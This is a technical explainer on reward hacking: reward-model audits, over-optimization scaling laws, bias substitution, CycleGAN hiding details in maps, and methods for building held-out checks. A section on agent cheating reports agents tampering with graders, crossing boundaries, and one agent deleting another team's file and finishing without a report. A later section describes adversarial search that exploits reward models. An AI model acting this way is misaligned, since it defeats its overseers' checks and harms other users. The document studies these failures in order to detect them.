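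A component can contribute a large term to the verdict and still have little effect on it. To test this, Nadaf replaced one component's output for the preferred answer with its output for the rejected answer, then reran the rest of the network. The components with the largest terms were not the ones whose replacement changed the score most. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. In one example, the largest term came from the last layer, but replacing that layer's output had almost no effect, while replacing part of the first layer changed the score by 30 points. Early layers supply information to all the later layers, and the later layers can often compensate for one another. The test used only three answer pairs per model, so the exact correlations are uncertain, but the decomposition alone is not enough to identify a cause.

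Nadaf also looked for directions in the internal state that correspond to concepts. In one model, moving the state towards "agreement" raised the score linearly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a score of the form w·h changes linearly along any direction in h. Moving towards "confidence" and moving towards its opposite, "hedging", also raised the score, by similar amounts, so these directions probably contain something besides the concepts they are named after.

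Sparse autoencoders give a more detailed view by rewriting an internal state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses them to detect paraphrases that reverse a reward model's preference. On a set of safety questions, a classifier using the ordinary internal states was right 51% to 56% of the time, close to guessing, while one using the sparse features was right 92% to 95% of the time. The sparse features are computed from the same internal states, so the information was already there. One likely reason for the gap is that the method averages over the words of an answer. Signals in the ordinary states can cancel in the average, but the sparse features separate them at each word first.

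Detecting the failures was easier than repairing them. A correction based on the sparse features restored the right order for 81% to 100% of the answers with added phrases such as "This response is helpful and safe", but for only 21% to 65% of the paraphrased ones. The first result also assumes that the added phrases don't change an answer's meaning, which is doubtful because a false safety label or warning arguably does.

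Fein and colleagues repair biases by creating blind directions on purpose. To find the direction for length, they subtract the average features of short correct answers from those of long correct answers and scale the result to length 1. They then remove this direction p from the features of every answer:

$$h'=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

Moving h along p does not change the new score. Removing the length direction reduced the bias, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models chose among 64 solutions to each maths problem, they picked a correct one 62.8% of the time, up from 62.1%.

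The method works less well when the direction it removes also contains useful information. Removing the directions for stated confidence raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. For agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues found no setting that reduced support for wrong suggestions without a drawback such as less support for right ones. Removing one bias can also lead later training to exploit another, so the audit has to cover more than the bias the developer set out to remove.

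## How training against a score moves errors to where it does not look

An audit of a reward model examines existing outputs. Training then changes the outputs, and what happens to an error depends on how it affects the score.

Neglect occurs when an error doesn't affect the score. The error then stays about as common as before, unless other changes to the model happen to affect it. Exploitation, often called reward hacking, occurs when outputs with an error score higher than outputs without it, so training makes the error more common. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object is an example of exploitation.

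The exp(r/β) formula from the previous section, where r is an answer's score and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, shows the difference. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain some error that is unrelated to anything else in the score. After training, the share of answers with the error is:

| Effect of the error on the score | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
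| None | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Adds 2 points | 7% | 36% | 97% |

Exploitation therefore occurs only when the error is linked to the score, and it gets worse as the optimizer gets stronger, which here means a lower β. The formula describes the end point of training, which a real run approaches over many steps, so a short run may end before a rare error has spread.

A score can indirectly encourage errors it does not measure. Suppose a score rewards detailed examples but ignores whether an answer includes a necessary warning, and answers have a length limit. Omitting the warning does not itself raise the score, but it makes room for another example, so training will tend to produce answers without the warning.

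### Details hidden in a map

An image translator shows such an indirect link clearly. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied a system that turns aerial photographs into maps and maps into photographs. (Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.) The system, CycleGAN, trains on unpaired images, so there is no target map for a given photograph. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns a map y into a photograph. Adversarial losses penalise maps and photographs that do not look real. A cyclic consistency loss penalises any change after a round trip:

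$$\|G(F(x))-x\|+\|F(G(y))-y\|$$

The round trip should make the map show what is in the photograph. But an ordinary map does not show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree. Many photographs therefore match the same map, and G should not be able to recover the original from it.

Chu and colleagues trained the system on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. They then gave it a new photograph of a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed only plain grey there, but G rebuilt the dots in the right places. Nearly every photograph they tried gave a similar result. The two losses explain how this happens:

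1. The cyclic loss stays high unless the map contains details such as the dots.
2. Drawing the dots visibly would make the map look unrealistic and raise the adversarial loss.
3. A very faint, fine pattern in the map can encode the dots while the map still looks real.
4. The gradient of the cyclic loss passes through G to F, so F learns which faint patterns make G draw which details. G trains at the same time and becomes more sensitive to them.

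Chu and colleagues describe G as contributing to this. As training went on, they could make G produce a photograph of their choice with fainter and fainter changes to a map.

Adaptive histogram equalization, which increases contrast within each small neighbourhood of an image, amplified the pattern and revealed fine variation in areas of the generated maps that had looked plain. A real map treated the same way did not show this extra variation.

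They also damaged the maps to see what G relied on. Noise too faint to see, with a standard deviation of 3 out of 256 brightness levels, changed the rebuilt photographs nearly as much as far stronger noise did. Saving a map as a JPEG, which discards some fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across neighbouring pixels had little effect, so most of the information about the photograph was in high-frequency detail rather than in the visible map.

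In another test, they edited a tree into a grass field in two copies of a photograph, at a different place in each. Each edit slightly changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, G drew both trees.

Under the adversarial loss alone, a faint pattern in the maps would have been an error that training left uncorrected, and probably harmless. The cyclic loss made the pattern useful for carrying details missing from the map. Chu and colleagues suggest giving the map an extra channel for these details, so that the networks do not need to encode them in a faint pattern. They also warn that any loss that passes one network's output through another, including perceptual losses, could have this problem.

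### How far the true score rises before it falls

When a reward model supplies the score, exploitation usually starts gradually, and at first raising the score also improves the outputs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how long this improvement lasts. Because human judgments would have cost too much, the researchers replaced them with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold score, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs to serve as proxies. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score.

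They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the original one. This is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. For best-of-n sampling it has an exact formula. Let u be the share of the original model's answers that score below the chosen one. For a random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, it has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and the average logarithm of this density is

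$$\text{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

With d = √KL as the distance from the original policy, these two formulas fitted the gold score R:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The fitted constants α and β describe, respectively, the initial gain and how quickly it fades. This β is not the penalty strength used above. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its prediction at n = 60,000.

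Setting the derivative of the best-of-n formula to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, where KL is 6.25 and n is about 1,400:

| Answers sampled (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

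Beyond 1,400 answers, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls (proxy divergence). Most of the gain in gold score comes within the first 100 answers, and going from 100 to 1,400 adds only 0.07. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at ln d = α/β − 1. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the peak is 1.36, at a d of about 2.7.

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline. Suppose the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then favors high true scores and high noise equally, so on average half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the true score. The true score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in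 those data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

Larger proxies had a smaller β for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, so they withstood more optimization. Larger policies gained less from training but peaked at almost the same KL. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method does not carry over to the other. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, because the gold score at a given KL was the same with or without the penalty. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

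The study could not capture every kind of exploitation. The gold model is a reward model of the same family as the proxies, so both may fail to penalize the same errors. The study also leaves out errors that fool people, because it treats the gold score as the truth.

### What later work confirmed and revised

Some newer methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that these methods over-optimize too. The paper measures quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. The reinforcement learning formula fits these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Adding a correction for length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

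Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of comparison data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. They assume that the true scores of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the training data contain M comparisons and the policy can move by a KL of at most K, they prove that the average gain in true score is at most

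$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The limit from K explains why the gain starts out proportional to √KL. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about any others. The policy can do no better than to pick the best of these, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 ln N) on average.

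K should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Ten times as many comparisons justify an increase in KL of about 2.3. In best-of-n sampling, KL is close to ln n − 1, so that increase corresponds to about ten times as many answers per prompt.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score for any n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, and only the larger proxies gave clear evidence against it. The rule still fitted well when random noise had reversed a third of the labels.

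Collecting more data helps, but slowly. As the number of comparisons M grows from 600 to 300,000, √(ln M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. The theory also assumes that the proxy makes the best possible use of its data, in which case the true score levels off instead of falling. A fall therefore shows that the proxy has learned something wrong, not just that it has too little data. The experiments did not use human judgments or full reinforcement learning.

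### What happens after one bias is removed

*Reward Bias Substitution* shows that penalizing length, an obvious fix for a proxy that rewards it, can strengthen a different bias. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with reinforcement learning against a leading open reward model. They subtracted λ points per 100 tokens from each score, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each version four times.

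| Measurement | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with written answers | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the fix had worked. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, which shows that the penalty caused both changes.

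Confidence probably rose because hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it. Many reward models already give hedged answers lower scores, as the audit by Fein and colleagues in the previous section found. But the experiment does not show that greater confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Shorter answers leave less room to work out a fact, which could have lowered accuracy by itself.

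The paper also proves that a fixed set of test answers cannot always reveal such a failure. Suppose a reward model adds up three features of an answer, which we can call length, confidence and quality, and only quality matters. The repair removes length from the sum. If the features of the original model's answers follow a normal distribution, training raises the average of each feature by its covariance with the score, divided by β, the strength of the KL penalty. Removing length from the score therefore lowers each average by that feature's covariance with length, divided by β. The table shows the effect for four original models, with β = 1:

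| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The side effect can go either way. If length and confidence had a negative covariance, the repair would raise confidence, as in the experiment.

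The reward model, the repair and the test answers are the same in all four rows, so every score computed from the test answers is the same too. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every test answer. The outcomes differ because of how the features vary together in the answers of the model being trained, and the test set contains no information about that. To tell the outcomes apart, a developer has to train one model with the repair and one without it, then compare their answers on quality and on the other features. (If the test answers come from the original model itself, reweighting them can estimate the result, but not reliably when training favours answers that the original model rarely gives.)

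A re-test of a published correction for length bias shows a related problem. The method adjusts scores so that they no longer rise with length across a collection of answers. Over five reward models, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n sampling compares answers to the same prompt, and there the correlation often got worse. On general instructions, it became negative for four of the models, and for three of these it was stronger than before. On school maths problems, it was positive for all five models and stronger than before for four. In one case, the accuracy of the chosen maths answers fell by 3.6 points.

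*Reward Bias Substitution* also surveys 30 published works on repairing such biases. In five of them, counting the paper's own re-tests, true performance fell in at least one setting. Another 12 measured an improvement in the trained model but did not report enough other features to rule out a new bias. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on the trained model's true performance, and none of the 30 measured how confident a trained model's answers were.

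It is hard to predict which feature will change. In the training experiment, a length penalty did not significantly change sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. One might have expected an increase, because sycophantic answers can be shorter. Across 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who described their own bad behaviour, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

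### Image generators trained on preference scores

Exploitation of a score is easier to see in images. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro against three scores, separately and in one combination. HPS predicts which image people will prefer. GDino uses an object detector to check that the requested objects are present, and ORM uses a vision-language model to judge whether the image matches the prompt.

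Each score rose when the generator trained on it, while others fell. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures whose objects matched the prompt less well. Training on GDino or ORM produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects and lowered scores for beauty and human preference. Combining HPS with GDino gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the pictures were still oversaturated.

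All the trained generators also drew impossible structures, such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether the scores penalise these faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one image that had such a fault and one that did not.

| Score | Sound image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
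| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |

The researchers describe the faults as reward hacking, but for the three scores used in training, these numbers fit neglect better. HPS preferred the intact image only slightly more often than chance, and GDino and ORM mostly gave both images the same score, so none of them rewarded the faults on average. Training changed the pictures in other ways, and nothing in the scores kept the limbs and rackets intact. The oversaturated colours are a clearer case of exploitation, because HPS favours vivid images. Training on Aesthetic Score might lead to structural faults through exploitation as well, because it rated the faulty image higher in 58% of pairs.

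The two problems call for different repairs. A neglected error needs a term that penalises it, and Hong and colleagues built one by tuning the instructions of an existing vision-language model on about 200 example images. It gave the sound image the higher score in 161 of the 202 pairs. On a separate benchmark, the generator's rating for realism was 0.36 before training, 0.45 after training on HPS alone and 0.58 after training on HPS with the new term. HPS training therefore made the images more realistic by this measure despite the faults. Adding the new term lowered the rating for beauty from 0.61 to 0.55, possibly because it reduced the exaggerated colours. (A later section covers artifacts that lower FID.)

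### How often current agents cheat

Agents are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line. They can exploit a score by changing files, skipping steps or tampering with the program that grades them. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published test results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table also includes figures from two news reports on the tracker, Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

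| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

According to Faisal, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent assigned to free space in a shared storage area deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

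The rates depend on the tasks and on the definition of cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested somewhat older models on cybersecurity tasks and counted as cheating any shortcut that broke the rules or went outside the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. With 475 runs per model, each rate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the order of the three GPT models is uncertain.

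All the models in Gray Swan's test face the same scenarios, so the large differences in how often they cheat reflect the models more than the graders. An agent that rarely cheats may have noticed a gap in the grader and left it alone, so a low cheating rate does not show that the grader has few blind directions or that it would be safe to train against. Thousands of training steps could find and reinforce a shortcut that an agent almost never takes in a test.

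Cheating rates also don't count neglect. An agent that breaks no rule but writes slow or insecure code has not cheated, even if the tests miss the problem.

The method used to detect cheating can also miss some of it. Asking the agent is unreliable, since AISI found that models described their attempts to cheat as wrong less than half the time. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and language-model judges can also be unreliable, and instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses them. This makes the count more reliable for the planted shortcuts, but an agent could still find one that nobody planted.

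## Designing a check in a different representation

Whether training neglects an error or exploits it, the training score gives no warning. A developer can look for such errors by measuring the same outputs in a different representation, but this alternative-domain check has to meet four requirements:

1. It must respond to errors that the loss misses.
2. It must respond to the real goal.
3. Nobody may train on it or use it to select models.
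4. It must be cheap enough to repeat.

A check that uses a different formula from the loss may still measure the same thing. If a network trains on squared pixel error, the squared error of the full Fourier coefficients is the same number, so checking it adds no information. Comparing the power at each frequency can give a different result from the loss, because blur removes power from the high frequencies.

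A check can also respond to errors that the loss misses and still be useless. A loss on magnitudes ignores the phases of a speech recording, but a check that compared phases would flag delays that nobody hears. To test the first two requirements before training, a developer can take good outputs, damage some in ways that matter and change others in ways that do not. Wronski's photographs suit this test because the blurred copy and the shifted copy have the same squared error. A check on a pixel loss should penalise the blur and ignore the shift.

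The third requirement makes the check a held-out check. Using the check to choose between models can bias its scores, even if no model is trained on it. Suppose a developer saves 100 equally good copies of a model and keeps the one with the best check score. If random error in the scores has a standard deviation of 1 point, the chosen copy will appear about 2.5 points better than it is. If the copies differ in quality, selection also favours those whose faults lie in directions the check cannot detect.

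Repeating the check during training matters because a measurement taken only at the end can show that something went wrong but not when. A panel of radiologists cannot rank images after every thousand training steps, but a developer can run an automatic check that needs little compute at frequent intervals. A few human comparisons can then confirm that the check still tracks the goal.

### When the loss and the check miss the same errors

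Suppose the loss uses a linear formula to reduce an output of 100 numbers to 40. Errors in at least 60 independent directions then don't change the loss. If a check computes 40 other numbers directly from the output, the loss and the check together may miss as few as 20 directions. But a check that computes its numbers from the loss's 40 misses every direction the loss does. For the same reason, a late layer of a network cannot reveal an error that an early layer of the same network has erased.

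Separate networks can share blind directions too. Two networks trained to sort photographs into the same categories may both discard details that don't help with the sorting, and two reward models trained on the same comparisons may both have learned to reward length. Language models used as judges may have the same problem, as Gehrmann's comparison of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested.

A developer can test whether a candidate check shares the training score's mistakes by running both on outputs that people have already judged. Suppose people have compared 1,000 pairs, and the training score and the check each rank the worse output higher in 200 of them. If their mistakes were unrelated, the check would be right on about 160 of the 200 pairs that the training score gets wrong. If it is right on only 50 of them, it is a poor check, although its overall accuracy is 80% in both cases. Some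 overlap is normal because some pairs are hard for any measure, so it helps to compare several candidates.

For small changes, a developer can find directions that neither measure detects by applying the eigenvalue analysis of Berardino and colleagues to both Jacobians together. Judged pairs have a different weakness, because they contain ordinary outputs and training may produce unusual ones. A developer has to search for the unusual outputs to cover them.

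### Maximum differentiation

Even an image of 8 by 8 pixels with only two brightness values per pixel has about 18 billion billion possible versions, so no collection of rated images can cover them all. In *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, Wang and Simoncelli (2008) therefore use a computer to construct the images on which two measures disagree most, and ask people to judge only those.

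The simplest example compares two measures of the contrast between a square and its darker background. One is the difference in brightness, and the other is that difference divided by the background's brightness. Suppose brightness can range from 10 to 100, and the search starts with a background of 20 and a square of 40.

| Measure held fixed | One extreme | Other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Difference, at 20 | 10, 30 (ratio 2) | 80, 100 (ratio 0.25) |
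| Ratio, at 1 | 10, 20 (difference 10) | 50, 100 (difference 50) |

The difference has the same value for both images in the first row, so if people see clearly more contrast in one of them, the difference is a poor measure of contrast. The second row tests the ratio in the same way.

Photographs have too many pixels to solve for the extremes directly, so Wang and Simoncelli approach them in small steps:

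1. Add random noise to a photograph to get a starting image.
2. Compute the gradients of both measures with respect to the pixels. Call them g₁ for the measure to hold fixed and g₂ for the one to push.
3. Remove from g₂ the part that points along g₁:

$$g=g_2-\frac{g_2\cdot g_1}{g_1\cdot g_1}\,g_1$$

4. Move the image a small step along g to raise the second measure, or against g to lower it.
5. The step may have changed the first measure slightly, so move along its new gradient until it returns to its original value.
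6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the image stops changing, then swap the two measures and start again.

With two pixels, if g₁ is (1, 1) and g₂ is (3, 1), then g is (1, −1). Brightening the first pixel and darkening the second by the same small amount leaves the first measure unchanged and raises the second.

Wang and Simoncelli used this search to compare squared error with SSIM. They started from ten photographs at ten noise levels and produced 200 pairs of images, half with equal squared error and half with equal SSIM. Five people, one of them an author, chose the better-looking image in each pair. At the lowest noise levels, they could only guess. At medium and high levels, they could tell images with equal squared error apart much more easily than images with equal SSIM, so SSIM was the better measure. SSIM still failed in some cases. One image had the same SSIM as its partner, but its damage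 was concentrated in a few glaring spots, and at high noise levels people disagreed about which of two images with equal SSIM looked better.

To evaluate a check, a developer can vary an output to raise and lower the check's score while holding the training loss fixed. If people see a clear difference in quality between the resulting outputs, in the direction the check predicts, then the check detects important errors that the loss misses. The reverse search, which holds the check's score fixed and varies the loss, is less important because the check doesn't need to detect errors that the loss already corrects.

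If the search finds no visible difference, that is only weak evidence that the measure is sound, because the steps can get stuck before they reach the most extreme image. A visible difference is evidence against the measure however the search found it. But the images may look unnatural, and the faults they show may then be ones that training would never produce. The search also cannot prove that a measure is correct, and Wang and Simoncelli recommend it as an addition to ordinary tests on rated images. The open-source library plenoptic runs the procedure on pairs of image measures, as its *MAD Competition Usage* explains.

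### Searching for disagreement between reward models

Small gradient steps do not work directly on text, because no word lies halfway between two others. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly. If r₁ is the score from the reward model under test and r₂ the score from the other, an answer to prompt x earns

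$$\begin{cases} r_1-\lambda r_2 & \text{if } r_1>T(x)\\ r_1-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold T(x) is the average r₁ of an ordinary model's answers to the prompt, and C is large enough that any answer with r₁ below T(x) gets a lower reward than any answer above it.

The weight λ is usually greater than 1, and Bukharin and colleagues tried values from 8 to 12. With equal weights, an answer with scores of 5 and 2 gets a reward of 3, and so does an answer with scores of 1 and −2. The first may be excellent, with the two scores differing only in how high they are. At λ = 10, the first gets −15 and the second gets 21, so the search concentrates on answers that the other reward model scores low. In a simulated test, equal weights cut the success rate from 93% to 16%.

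The researchers then attacked three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the new answer to another answer but a judge preferred the other answer. The human judges assessed 50 pairs per method and did not know which method had produced them.

| Reward model under attack | Success by human judges | By DeepSeek-R1 | By Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
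| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Replacing words with synonyms succeeded only 13% to 20% of the time by human judgment. Ordinary training against the reward model succeeded 18% to 24% of the time when continued well past its best point. The search found a different weakness in each model. Skywork Gemma gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron gave them to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B gave them to answers without punctuation.

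The table also contains evidence of shared blind directions. Llama 405B mostly agreed with people about the bad answers, except when the reward model under attack was also a Llama model. Those answers may have been harder to judge, since DeepSeek-R1's rate was also lowest for that model, but its rate dropped far less. A developer who used only Llama 405B as the judge would have concluded that the Llama-based reward model was fairly robust.

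Small disagreements between reward models are a poor guide to answer quality. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models on the same simulated data in different random orders and treated a larger reward model's scores as the true ones. The correlation between disagreement and true quality was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for answers from the search, where disagreement was much larger. A developer should therefore inspect the most extreme disagreements instead of marking down every answer on which two models differ a little.

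The researchers acknowledge that the search misses any bad answer that both reward models score highly. Training the attacking model also took as much compute as ordinary policy training, about 12 hours on 16 GPUs, so the search is better suited to testing a new reward model than to repeated checks during a training run.

Selecting disagreements from existing answers takes less work. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, collected five answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with ten reward models. For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, they chose the ten cases where the two models disagreed most, so only 450 cases needed a judgment. The resulting ranking differed considerably from RewardBench 2's, and one model that did well on RewardBench 2 came last.

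The judge was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which may share some of the reward models' faults. The reward models agreed with it in 25% to 92% of their cases, but these figures are only useful for ranking the models. In most of the selected cases the two reward models prefer different answers, so the judge agrees with only one of them, and the ten rates average about 50% however good or bad the models are. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) applies the same idea to language models and has people rate the answers. People can give both answers low ratings, which reveals failures that two models share.

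### One image generator, six feature spaces

Another way to compare representations is to train copies of the same model on different ones and score every copy in all of them. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) did this for image generators in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*. They trained directly on the Fréchet distance, which compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features of real images (r) and generated images (g):

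$$\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

A reliable estimate needs tens of thousands of images, too many to compute gradients for at every step. Yang and colleagues kept running averages of the features of recently generated images and passed gradients only through the latest 1,024.

They measured the distance in six feature spaces. Inception and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks. The other four are Transformers, of which DINOv2 learned from images without labels, MAE learned to fill in hidden parts of images, and SigLIP and CLIP learned to match images with captions. Raw distances in these spaces are not comparable. Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which generators do not train on, have a distance from the training photographs of 0.04 in MAE features and 56.87 in ConvNeXt features. Yang and colleagues therefore divide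 by this distance:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{distance from generated images to training images}}{\text{distance from validation images to training images}}$$

Real validation images score exactly 1. Before the extra training, the generator's distance in CLIP features was about 130.6, compared with 5.6 for validation images, a ratio of 23.3. The formula sums squared differences, so images twice as far from the training images in feature space have a ratio of 4, although Yang and colleagues interpret a ratio of 2 as twice as far.

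The next table shows results for a small generator that produces an image in one step. Lower is better in every column, and all columns except FID show ratios.

| Trained on | FID | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP | CLIP | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 3.31 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
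| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 0.34 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 1.92 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 0.85 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |
| Real validation images | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

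None of these generators was trained on CLIP features, so the CLIP column can serve as a held-out check. Training on Inception features cut FID by three quarters but the CLIP ratio by only a tenth. Training on SigLIP features more than doubled FID but cut the CLIP ratio by more than half. A developer who looked only at FID would have concluded that training on SigLIP features made the generator worse.

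CLIP and SigLIP both learned from captions, so CLIP is only a partly independent check on SigLIP. Shared features may explain part of the improvement, but not all of it, since training on MAE, which uses no captions, also cut the CLIP ratio to 13.19. Inception and ConvNeXt have similar architectures and both trained on ImageNet's categories, so FID is likewise a weaker check on a ConvNeXt loss than on the others. Training on ConvNeXt halved FID, while training on any of the Transformers alone raised it.

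The average of the six ratios can also hide changes in individual ratios. Before the extra training, the SigLIP and CLIP ratios together made up two thirds of the average. The rise in FID from 3.31 to 7.71 added only about 0.4 to it, which the large improvement in the SigLIP ratio more than offset. Looking at each ratio separately helps, starting with those for features the generator did not train on.

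### When FID improves and the other measures get worse

Yang and colleagues also trained JiT-B, a small version of Li and He's pixel generator, on Inception features to produce an image in one step instead of the original 50 denoising steps. FID fell from 3.71 to 0.76, better than for real validation images, but the average ratio rose from 15.65 to 22.48. The two measures therefore rank the models in opposite order, though the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the number of steps also changed.

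For JiT-H, a larger version, FID fell from 1.97 to 0.72, while the MAE ratio rose from 5.65 to 13.21 and the SigLIP ratio from 11.91 to 20.70. The CLIP ratio barely changed, from 20.40 to 19.44, so a developer whose only held-out check was CLIP would have missed the deterioration in MAE and SigLIP.

In a stress test, the researchers trained the one-step generator on Inception-based scores at 100 times the usual learning rate. The images had obvious artifacts and unnatural colours, and the average ratio rose to 50.66. Yet FID improved from 3.31 before training to 2.09.

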